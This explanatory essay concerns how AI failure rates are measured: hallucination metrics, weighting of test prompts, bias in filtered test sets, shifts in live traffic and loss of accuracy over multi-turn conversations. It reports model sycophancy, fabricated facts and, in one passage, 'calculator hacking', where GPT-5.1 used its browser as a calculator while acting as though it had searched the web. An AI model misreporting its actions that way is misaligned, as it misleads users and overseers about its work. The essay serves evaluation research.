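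Whether a model appears to invent facts more or less often can also depend on whether the inventions are labeled hallucination or deception. GPT-5.5's hallucination results showed an improvement, but OpenAI's check for deceptive behavior on representative ChatGPT prompts suggested that "fabricated facts" had become more common than in GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that its process for removing personal details from conversations caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other.

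### How GPT-5 improved by 13% on one test and 78% on another

The GPT-5 results show how much the measured effect of a single model change can depend on the choice of measure. SimpleQA is a set of factual questions with short answers, and OpenAI ran it without web access. The other rows below come from prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in OpenAI's system card, gives the absolute rates. Despite its title, the chart reports an offline evaluation, because the models wrote new replies to prepared prompts.

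| Measure | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA, no web | 46% | 40% | 13% |
| False claims, representative prompts with browsing | 12.7% | 4.5% | 65% |
| Replies with a major error, same prompts | 22.0% | 4.8% | 78% |

The gap between 65% and 78% comes mostly from the severity of the errors. If major and minor errors had fallen equally, the per-response rate should have fallen by no more than about 70%, as the number of false claims per reply did. Major errors therefore probably fell more than minor ones, or became more concentrated in a few replies.

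The larger gap, between 13% and 65%, has several possible causes. Browsing is the obvious one, because a model that can look up an obscure date doesn't need to remember it. A later release shows that web access can affect the size of an improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* (2026) reports four reductions in hallucination relative to earlier models:

| Prompts | With the web | Without the web |
|---|---|---|
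| Medicine, law, finance and similar | 26.8% | 19.7% |
| Conversations that users flagged for errors | 22.5% | 9.6% |

But browsing can't be the main explanation for GPT-5. OpenAI also tested it on LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on these prompts, both with and without browsing. If web access were the only important difference, GPT-5 Thinking should have improved by more than 13% on SimpleQA, because it improved so much on these prompts without the web.

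The kind of question probably matters more. A model can write a good biography without including a birth year it might get wrong, but a SimpleQA question may be about that year, and the model then has to either give a year or decline to answer. Open-ended prompts give a model many more ways to avoid an error, and OpenAI had specifically tried to reduce hallucination on complex, open-ended questions.

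GPT-5 Thinking's wrong-answer rate on SimpleQA was six percentage points lower than o3's, mostly because it declined to answer more often. It declined about 5% of the questions, while o3 declined almost none. It answered 55% correctly, compared with 54% for o3.

In an open-ended reply, a model can decline to make a doubtful claim by leaving it out, and the reader won't notice. o3's replies averaged 7.7 correct claims and about 1.1 false ones, while GPT-5 Thinking's averaged 7.2 and 0.3. Shorter replies alone don't explain the drop in false claims, because cutting o3's claims at random would have removed about seven true ones for every false one. Neither error rate would show that users also lost a little information.

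The type of question can also change how much one new model appears to improve over another. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts but 37.3% fewer on user-flagged conversations. For the August 2026 models, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three of the company's hallucination sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna also cut them by roughly 60% on high-stakes prompts, but by only about 30% on the other two sets. Someone who saw only the high-stakes results would think the two models had improved equally.

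The representative prompts with browsing are clearly a better guide than SimpleQA to what ChatGPT users experience. SimpleQA is more relevant to software that calls a model without web access, a setup OpenAI says is common among its API customers.

### Wrong answers as a share of what?

Hallucination rates on short-answer tests can also use different denominators. The GPT-5 system card describes SimpleQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declined. This follows from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which divides two models' results into right, wrong and declined, with shares that add up to 100%.

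The same results give very different rates with other denominators. The last two columns below are calculated from OpenAI's published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong (share of all questions) | Declined | Wrong, share of attempted questions | Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
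| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-5 Thinking nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |

The full GPT-5 Thinking model hallucinates on a larger share of all questions than its mini and nano versions, but on the smallest share of the questions it attempts. The smaller models can answer far fewer questions correctly, but they decline more than half the time. Users can judge how far to trust an answer by the rate for attempted questions. The last column shows how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't give the right one.

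OpenAI argues that tests have encouraged guessing by ranking models on accuracy alone. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" scores nothing. On accuracy, o4-mini beats GPT-5 Thinking mini by 24% to 22%, even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI proposes penalizing confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty.

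AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scores models in this spirit. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to measure both whether models recall facts and whether they decline when they don't know. Its questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its net score rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and leaves refusals neutral. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version's results page, defines the hallucination rate separately as

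$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

This is the rate in the last column of the SimpleQA table, with partly correct answers added to the denominator. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The 51% means that when Astra failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time, and otherwise declined or got the answer partly right. It is not the share of all Astra's answers that were wrong.

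In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. These figures imply that it answered about 22% of all questions wrong, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11% and a net score of 54, which implies that it got about 59% of questions right and 5% wrong. Gemini answered fewer questions correctly than Fable, but it was much less likely to give a wrong answer to the rest.

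A developer who wants to use this rate to estimate how often users get wrong answers also needs to know what share of their questions the model answers correctly. If a model with a 51% hallucination rate answered 98% of its users' factual questions correctly, it would give wrong answers to about 1% of them. A more cautious model with an 11% rate would also give wrong answers to about 1% if it answered only 91% correctly.

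## How prompt selection and the mix of users change the rate

Two developers can agree on what counts as sycophancy, test the same model with the same grader, and still measure different rates, because they give the model different conversations. Conversations come in types, such as coding questions, homework and relationship advice. If type *k* makes up a share $s_k$ of all conversations, and the model fails on a fraction $f_k$ of them, the overall rate is

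$$R = \sum_k s_k f_k.$$

The developer chooses the share of each prompt type in an offline test, whereas the shares in live traffic depend on what users send. A developer who wants a hard test raises the shares of the types with high failure rates.

In Anthropic's guidance conversations, the overall sycophancy rate was 9%. Relationship conversations contributed 3 percentage points of that (12% of conversations times a 25% rate). Spirituality had a higher rate, 38%, but contributed less than 2 points because it made up less than 5% of guidance conversations, according to ThePrint. The other guidance conversations must have had a rate of about 5%. A test with equal numbers of relationship, spirituality and other guidance conversations would therefore give a rate of about 23% for the same model. ThePrint also reports that Anthropic has not made spirituality a priority because so few conversations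 are about it.

The shares also depend on what a developer counts. Anthropic kept one conversation per user, so someone who talks to Claude all day counts as much as an occasional user. Williams and colleagues sampled individual user messages, which gives more weight to heavy users and long conversations. Heavy users ask for different things. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot during 2024. Programming made up about 9% of conversations among people active on more than 25 days and 5% among those active on ten days or fewer.

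### Converting a test result into a live rate

A developer who knows the live shares can correct for a skewed test by giving each test conversation a weight. If type *k* has share $q_k$ in the test and $s_k$ in live traffic, each conversation of that type gets the weight $s_k/q_k$, and the estimated live rate is

$$\hat R_{\text{live}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{s_{k(i)}}{q_{k(i)}}\, g_i,$$

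where $k(i)$ is the type of conversation *i*, and $g_i$ is 1 if the model failed on it and 0 otherwise. A type that is ten times as common in the test as in traffic gets a weight of one tenth. With these weights, the test that gave 23% would give 9% again.

Correcting for how a sample was selected can change the measured rate considerably. Hicke and Tomlinson had a language model label whether each user's task had been completed, then had two people check a sample that overrepresented the rarer labels. The model agreed with the first person on 52% of the sample and with the second on 39%. After reweighting to the real distribution of labels, the estimated agreement was 72% for the first person and 81% for the second, which reversed their order.

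OpenAI applies a much cruder correction to its fairness test, which checks whether a model gives more stereotyped answers depending on whether the user's name is typically male or female. It chose prompts about ten times harder than normal traffic and divides the score by ten. This makes the scores more realistic, but it can't correct a comparison between models because every score is divided by the same number.

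Proper reweighting has problems too. The developer may not know the live shares, especially for a product that hasn't launched. The formula also assumes that the test conversations of each type are typical of that type in live traffic. Hard-prompt sets break this assumption because developers include more conversations about self-harm, for example, and also pick the hardest ones. Reweighting can't account for a type that is missing from the test. It also doesn't help with a type that no model fails, like OpenAI's extremism prompts, because zero failures times any weight is still zero.

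Even if a developer knows exactly what share of live conversations each type makes up, the estimate can be too noisy to use. Suppose that 90% of live conversations are routine, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 10% ask for advice, with a failure rate of 2%. The live rate is 0.29%. The developer tests the model on 990 advice conversations and ten routine ones, so each routine conversation gets a weight of 90 to match live use. Over many such tests, the estimate would average 0.29%. But in about 99% of them, the model will pass all ten routine conversations, and the estimate will be around 0.2%. In the rest, one routine failure will push it above 9%.

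A standard formula for the effective sample size describes this loss of precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of conversation *i*. Here it gives about 12, so the thousand test conversations are worth roughly a dozen random ones.

A milder skew improves precision. For a fixed number of conversations, sampling each type in proportion to $s_k\sqrt{f_k(1-f_k)}$ gives the most precise estimate. In this example, about a third of the test conversations should ask for advice, instead of a tenth. That test would need about 38% fewer conversations than a random sample to reach the same precision. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately skewing the sample in this way, then correcting for the skew, to measure very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a random sample of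 one million.

### Tests built from earlier failures

Many hard-prompt sets contain conversations in which an earlier model failed, which biases comparisons with that model. For example, an old model and a new one might each fail on 300 of the same 100,000 conversations, with 100 failures in common. Both would have a live failure rate of 0.3%. But if the developer builds a test from the old model's 300 failures, the old model will fail on all of them and the new one on only 100. The new model will seem to have eliminated two thirds of the failures, because the test omits the 200 conversations on which only the new model fails.

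The old model would also pass some of the prompts it previously failed if rerun, because replies vary from run to run. Developers should therefore rerun the old model instead of counting its recorded failures. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the prompts still overrepresent the old model's lasting weaknesses.

This may help explain why OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut failures by 89% on the new mental health test but by only 65% in production. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also gives results for two self-harm tests that OpenAI built before the August model launched. Failures on those tests fell by only about 45%, although the update also targeted self-harm. This evidence is only suggestive, because the training may have helped more with psychosis and mania than with self-harm.

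In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the bias directly with 18 language models. They started from four standard test sets and used one model at a time to filter out easy questions. For each model, an algorithm trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the questions, dropped the questions that most classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process. Nearly every model ranked lower on a test filtered against itself, usually by several places, and none ranked higher.

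The choice of filtering model also changed the other models' rankings. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models originally scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after filtering against the strongest model. Some of the reordering was noise, since small differences can easily change the order of models with such similar scores. The filtering also disproportionately kept questions on which human annotators disagreed. A set of hard sycophancy prompts could fill up with borderline cases in the same way.

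These were small models doing multiple-choice tasks, and all are now very old. But the bias comes from how developers select the questions, so there is no obvious reason it would not affect newer models. It mainly affects comparisons with the model whose failures were used to select the questions. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave biased answers to the prompts in OpenAI's fairness test. Those prompts would make GPT-4o-mini look unusually bad, but they give neither GPT-5.3 Instant nor GPT-5.5 Instant an obvious advantage over the other.

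Filtering prompts can also remove from a test the skills that the filtering model already has, as Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* If a later model loses one of those skills, the test won't detect the loss. GPT-5.1 also introduced a failure that developers could not have collected from earlier models' mistakes. It used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking.

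### A better model with a higher live rate

Live rates can also mislead, because what users ask for changes over time. Take the model from the earlier example, which fails on 0.1% of routine conversations and 2% of advice conversations. The company replaces it with a model that fails 20% less often on both types. Meanwhile, advice conversations grow from 10% to 25% of traffic.

| | Routine conversations | Advice conversations | Mix (routine/advice) | Live rate |
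|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.1% | 2% | 90/10 | 0.29% |
| New model | 0.08% | 1.6% | 75/25 | 0.46% |

The live rate rises by more than half even though the new model is better on both types, an example of Simpson's paradox. With the old mix, the new model would have had a live rate of 0.232%, so the better model lowered the rate by about 0.06 percentage points and the change in mix raised it by about 0.23. Even if advice had grown from 10% to only 14% of traffic, the new model's live rate would have been slightly higher than the old model's.

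A simultaneous A/B test avoids the problem because random assignment gives both models the same mix of users. The test would compare 0.29% with 0.232% at the old mix, or 0.575% with 0.46% at the new mix, and the new model's rate would be 20% lower either way. A before-and-after comparison compares 0.29% with 0.46%, which combines the effect of the model with the effect of the mix.

Random assignment makes the groups of users comparable, but the groups may still ask different things. A warmer model might encourage people to bring it more personal problems, which could raise its overall failure rate. An A/B test would correctly include this rise in the model's effect. To find out whether the replies themselves had got worse, the developer would still need the failure rate for each type of conversation. Those rates also help when there was no A/B test, because the developer can weight the rates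 from both periods by the same mix of conversations. This works only if the types are narrow enough, since the mix can also shift within a broad type such as "advice" that covers both recipes and divorce.

Real traffic can change within months. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Bing Copilot conversations, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual users changed their habits very little, and that most of the shift came from new users who behaved differently from earlier ones. A before-and-after comparison would therefore partly have reflected the arrival of new users.

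Williams and colleagues estimated more directly how much changing traffic affects failure rates. Using the same test setup, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and from its own. The failure rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5 in any category. That is smaller than their largest forecasting errors, but big enough to hide most improvements between releases. The difference isn't due only to users, because the earlier replies in the two sets of conversations also came from different models.

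### Who uses chatbots, and for what

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. Programming and self-expression each made up a relatively small share. A test set full of coding problems or emotional crises therefore doesn't reflect typical ChatGPT use, even if it covers the conversations where failures matter most.

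Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts declined steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. This may be partly because some work has moved to other products. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) suggests that Codex, the company's coding agent, is probably drawing technical work away from ChatGPT. When that happens, coding failures can disappear from ChatGPT's live rate even if no model has become better at coding.

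By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A developer can't reweight an English-only test to represent these users, because it doesn't include their conversations.

The subjects also differ between countries. Another study titled *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected complete chat histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, about 200,000 conversations in total. Health was a distinctive subject in India and Brazil, religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan, and self-reflection in Brazil. OpenAI's standard categories hide these differences by grouping such subjects under broad headings like practical guidance.

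In all four countries, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, rather than asking for information or requesting a task, grew from a few percent to about a fifth or more over three years. If models are more sycophantic in such conversations, as Claude was on relationships and spirituality, this trend alone would raise the live rate of sycophancy. The participants were paid online workers, two thirds of them men, so their histories don't represent their countries. Individual users also had a growing share of these conversations, which seems to conflict with the finding that Copilot users' habits stayed steady. But the Copilot study covered only six months and a product attached to a search engine.

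Gizmodo reports that people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in Chatterji and colleagues' study, and that work messages become more common with age. But OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that people over 35 were sending a growing share of messages in almost every country, with gains of more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. It also found that multimedia requests, such as making or analyzing images, had risen to 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026. A hard-prompt set from 2025 would probably contain few of them.

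Less has been published on how paying and non-paying users differ. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* notes that most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and that usage data from elsewhere may be skewed toward paid tools or businesses. The difference can matter for behavior, since sycophancy fell somewhat more among paying users from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The two groups may have asked about different things or used the product under different conditions, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without rates by type of conversation.

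### How WildChat differs from current use

Outside researchers rarely have access to production traffic, so many use WildChat, a dataset of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. The original release has about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% of conversations had two or fewer user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

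A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and includes conversations with GPT-4o and o1. The newer data is not necessarily more natural. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes in traffic late in the collection period, when people or programs sent many prompts with identical templates for tasks such as translation. To avoid most of this traffic when comparing WildChat with Copilot, they used only conversations from before September 2024.

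| Share of conversations | WildChat, light users | Copilot, light users | Copilot, heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing | 21.6% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Entertainment | 2.8% | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Shopping | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

WildChat's users resemble Copilot's heavy users more than its light ones, but even heavy Copilot users did much less programming and creative writing than WildChat's users. One likely reason is that WildChat's chatbot was on Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. Copilot is also an imperfect basis for comparison, since people often use it as a search engine. Still, the comparison shows that WildChat's users don't represent the average chatbot user well.

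Prompts also vary a lot within WildChat. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared English prompts from different periods and places using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 (completely different) to 1 (practically the same). Prompts from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, only 0.05. A few heavy users or automated scripts in each place could account for some of that gap. Still, the gap suggests that a WildChat sample can be up to date and yet unrepresentative of users in a particular country.

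Toxic conversations may be the most important omission for safety tests. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), the public release of WildChat-4.8M contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic. It therefore lacks many of the requests most likely to produce harassment or sexual content, and reweighting can't recover them.

### Conversations missing from live samples

Live samples also have gaps, mostly because companies limit which conversations they analyze. The table compares the live failure rates published by Williams and colleagues with OpenAI's public usage statistics, OpenAI Signals. The last column is an informed guess because the missing conversations are hard to study.

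| Missing traffic | Missing from | How it might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary chats | Live failure rates | More subjects that people don't want to save |
| Users who opted out of training | Both | More private or confidential subjects |
| Business accounts | Both | More work tasks |
| API and Codex traffic | Both | More automation and tool use |
| Conversations with attached files | Live failure rates | More claims about the contents of documents |
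| Users with a declared age under 18 | Usage statistics | More schoolwork, perhaps more companionship |

OpenAI (2026) describes the exclusion of minors and opted-out users from Signals as a privacy protection. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that leaving out business accounts and Codex probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Some evidence suggests that such traffic is different. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports that Anthropic found Claude's API customers much more likely to automate tasks than users of the consumer app.

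The effect on a live rate depends on how much traffic is missing and how often the model fails there. If a fraction *m* of conversations is missing, then

$$R_{\text{all}} = (1-m)\,R_{\text{sampled}} + m\,R_{\text{missing}}.$$

Suppose the sampled conversations have a failure rate of 0.29% and a fifth of all traffic is missing from the sample. The true rate is about 0.35% if the model fails twice as often in the missing traffic, and about 0.81% if it fails ten times as often. A larger sample of the permitted conversations would not narrow this range. Companies could narrow it by publishing the size of the missing share and running graders automatically on some of the excluded traffic where their privacy commitments allow it.

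## Conversation history, memory and simulated users

Even a test set that exactly matched the mix of live conversations could give the wrong rate, because its conversations don't change in response to the model's replies. Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a partner. One model replies that the partner is to blame, and the user asks how to break up. Another replies by asking what the partner said, and the user admits to having read the partner's private messages. The two conversations differ after a single reply, and each further exchange can widen the difference.

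In the notation from earlier, *h* is a conversation prefix and *S* is the system that replies. If *U* describes how the user responds, each turn works like this:

$$y_t \sim S(h_t), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim U(h_t, y_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = (h_t, y_t, u_{t+1}).$$

The system produces a reply $y_t$, the user answers with $u_{t+1}$, and both become part of the next prefix, so production traffic *P* depends partly on the deployed model. Before a release, real users have had few or no conversations with the new model, so a developer has to test it on prefixes from other sources.

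### Single prompts, fixed histories and evolving conversations

| Type of test | Earlier replies in the conversation | User's next message |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | None | None |
| Fixed history | From another model or a person | Written in advance |
| Evolving conversation | From the tested model | Responds to the tested model |

SimpleQA is a single-prompt test because each question stands alone. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes a fixed-history test. Professional script writers wrote dialogues, averaging about 11 turns, on subjects such as tutoring and customer service. At each point, a model read the dialogue so far and wrote the next turn, and people compared it with the writer's version. The model's turn never entered the dialogue, so a bad reply could not affect later turns.

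Fixed histories still show how a model responds to pressure, moods and mistakes already in a conversation, and including that history can change how models rank. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checked models for undesirable behaviors, such as a flattering tone, first on opening messages and then at every turn of real conversations. The rank correlation between the two tests was 0.73 across the 15 models that took both. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth and sixth on opening messages but 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, partly because they flattered users far more often in the longer ones. The longer conversations were a separate set, so some of the change may come from their subjects rather than their length.

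A fixed history can also put a model in a position it would not have reached by itself. Anthropic's stress test, for example, measures how well a new model recovers from an earlier model's flattery, but not how often the new model would start flattering users on its own.

In large tests with evolving conversations, another language model usually simulates the user. OpenAI introduced such tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, and describes the simulated users as "realistic, yet adversarial". Its fixed-history tests grade only the last reply, while the evolving ones grade every reply and report the share that is acceptable. These differences in grading and in how the conversation develops are one reason why GPT-5.6 Sol could do much worse than its predecessor in simulated self-harm conversations while its score on the fixed test barely changed.

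### From a rate per reply to a rate per conversation

Bad replies add up over a conversation in the same way that false claims add up over a reply. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a bad reply at each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation of 50 turns is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

It is only about 2% in a two-turn conversation. Many chatbot conversations are that short, so the 39% applies to a small group of heavy users, who may also be the most exposed to harm.

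Real turns are not independent, though, and the same 1% can produce very different results:

| How the bad replies occur | Share of 50-turn conversations with at least one |
|---|---|
| Independently, at 1% per turn | 39% |
| 0.2% chance after a good reply, 80% chance after a bad one | About 10% |
| Half of all replies are bad in 2% of conversations, and none in the rest | 2% |

In all three cases, about 1% of replies are bad. In the middle row, the model rarely starts to fail but usually keeps failing once it has started. A developer who tested it only on conversations with no earlier bad replies would measure 0.2%, a fifth of the real rate.

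This clustering occurs partly because some subjects prompt the behavior throughout a conversation, and partly because earlier text stays in the model's input and continues to influence it. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied this second effect in eight models, using tasks such as making bookings, where a user might give one value and later replace it with another. The experiments measured how much a model's preference between the two values shifted when the original value was hidden from it. After the user replaced it, the original value still had about 43% of the influence it had when it was current. Four turns after the change, half of the models relied more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other half showed no clear difference. A model's own earlier flattery could plausibly persist in the same way, although the experiments did not cover it.

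Users also affect the pattern by choosing when to leave. Someone who dislikes a reply may end the conversation before the model can fail again, while someone who enjoys being flattered may stay for another twenty messages. If so, bad replies will be concentrated in long conversations, and a sample of individual messages will contain more of them than a sample with one conversation per user.

### Tasks that unfold over several messages

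*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on conversation length. The researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests of coding, database queries, tool use, arithmetic, describing tables and summarizing documents, and split each into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the facts in separate messages. A small language model played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

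Laban's group ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, producing more than 200,000 conversations. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the task unfolded over several messages than when they received it all at once. They kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so splitting the instructions didn't make them much harder to understand. The models scored lower over several messages even though they could try more than once, with the conversation ending as soon as one attempt was correct.

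Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. A model's score near the top of its ten runs fell by only 16% on average, while the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a full solution too early and then built on it even after the user had supplied the right information. Such guessing resembles hallucination, because the model treats a detail it invented as something the user said. Repeating all the earlier parts of the instruction in every message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65%, still far below the 93% it achieved when given the complete instruction at once.

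The simulated users revealed exactly one fact per message, which real users rarely do, so the test may be too harsh in that respect. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also became much less reliable when Laban's group split the instructions into only two pieces. The simulated users were easier than real people in other ways, since they always supplied all the necessary information and never changed their minds.

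Newer models do somewhat better. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested models with simulated users who revealed details gradually, corrected earlier ones and switched between related tasks. Each conversation ended with the user wanting exactly what the original test question asked for, so the original answer key still worked. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 80.5% on arithmetic, from 80% to 71% on database queries and from 86% to 80% on software engineering. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software engineering, but only because it used up its allowance of tool calls, so that result reflects the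 test's limits as much as the model.

People also suggest changes and then decide against them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 414 tasks in which a rejected change should make no difference. For example, a user buying four bags might propose buying two and then decide to keep four. Eight models averaged 92% when they received the task in one message and 55% over several messages. The average fell to 51% when the user also asked two harmless clarifying questions, and to 47% when the user proposed a change and rejected it. Repeated proposals lowered accuracy further. In a longer version of the test, run on four models, four rejected proposals reduced it by 21 percentage points, compared with 8 points for four clarifications.

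The loss depends heavily on the task, as the scores of two of the newer models show:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna, one message | GPT-5.6 Luna, several | Claude Sonnet 5, one message | Claude Sonnet 5, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 95% | 77% | 95% | 65% |
| Code | 96% | 93% | 97% | 88% |
| Database queries | 94% | 43% | 94% | 42% |
| Tool use | 87% | 41% | 95% | 51% |

The database results look suspicious because seven of the eight models scored between 36% and 43% over several messages, though they differ greatly in ability. GPT-5.5 also lost far less on the database queries in Tack's experiment. How Chen's group split or scored these tasks may therefore account for part of the loss. Formatting can also affect scores. *Found in Conversation* (2026) notes that the checker for a similar tool-use test rejects some correct answers that aren't in the required format.

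There is also good evidence that models don't have to lose this much. *Found in Conversation* describes a training method that recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering, and at least one kept nearly all of its single-message performance. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to models misreading what users want, not to a lack of ability. It reduces the problem by having a second model rewrite the conversation as explicit instructions. If companies fix the problem at different speeds, single-prompt tests will become a worse guide to how their models rank in longer conversations.

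All of these experiments used artificial users. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used medical questions and follow-ups from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 out of 100 on the opening question to 59 on the first follow-up, while GPT-4o's fell from 58 to 50, so GPT-5's lead shrank from 17 points to about 9. However, the follow-up questions may be harder, and without a version of the test that puts everything in one message, we can't separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of the conversation.

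### Pressure and personal context

The evidence that repeated pressure increases sycophancy is weaker. Claude was sycophantic about twice as often in guidance conversations with pushback as in those without, but this doesn't show that pushback was the cause, since people may push back more on subjects where Claude is already more likely to be sycophantic.

A test can instruct its simulated users to pressure the model. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives each simulated user a personality and a hidden goal of drawing out a harmful reply, and encourages it to persist and change tactics when the model deflects, for up to six turns. Persistence alone can explain a large gap between such a test and live use. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, a user who is willing to try six times has a 47% chance of getting a harmful reply, compared with 10%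 for a user who gives up after one attempt.

Personal context can increase sycophancy even when the user applies no pressure. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and gave models this context before testing them. They measured how often models were too affirmative and how much they adopted the user's viewpoint. Profiles summarizing what a model remembered about the user were associated with the largest increases in excessive agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models adopted the user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it from the context.

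Some models also became more agreeable after reading artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so a longer input may have an effect whatever it reveals about the person. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes an experiment that can separate the effect of length from the effect of information about the user. It combines profiles that do or don't match the user with conversation histories that do or don't reveal a personality. A sycophancy test that starts every conversation without any history misses both effects, and would probably underestimate the rate for users with long histories.

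### The same question in 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared stateless replies, which a model gives without any memory of a user, with replies in people's own accounts. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States to paste 13 prompts into their usual chatbot and copy back the answers. They also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the developer interface.

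Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations of things like films, restaurants and companies. When asked about companies, the stateless model recommended Tesla in 93% of replies and Patagonia in 91%. In users' own accounts, the figures were 35% and 37%. For all nine prompts, answers were more varied in users' accounts.

This is strong evidence that stateless tests can give badly wrong estimates of how often a particular answer appears in use. But memory may not account for the whole difference, because the apps also have their own instructions and features, which the developer interface lacks. More varied answers aren't necessarily errors, since different people may need different recommendations.

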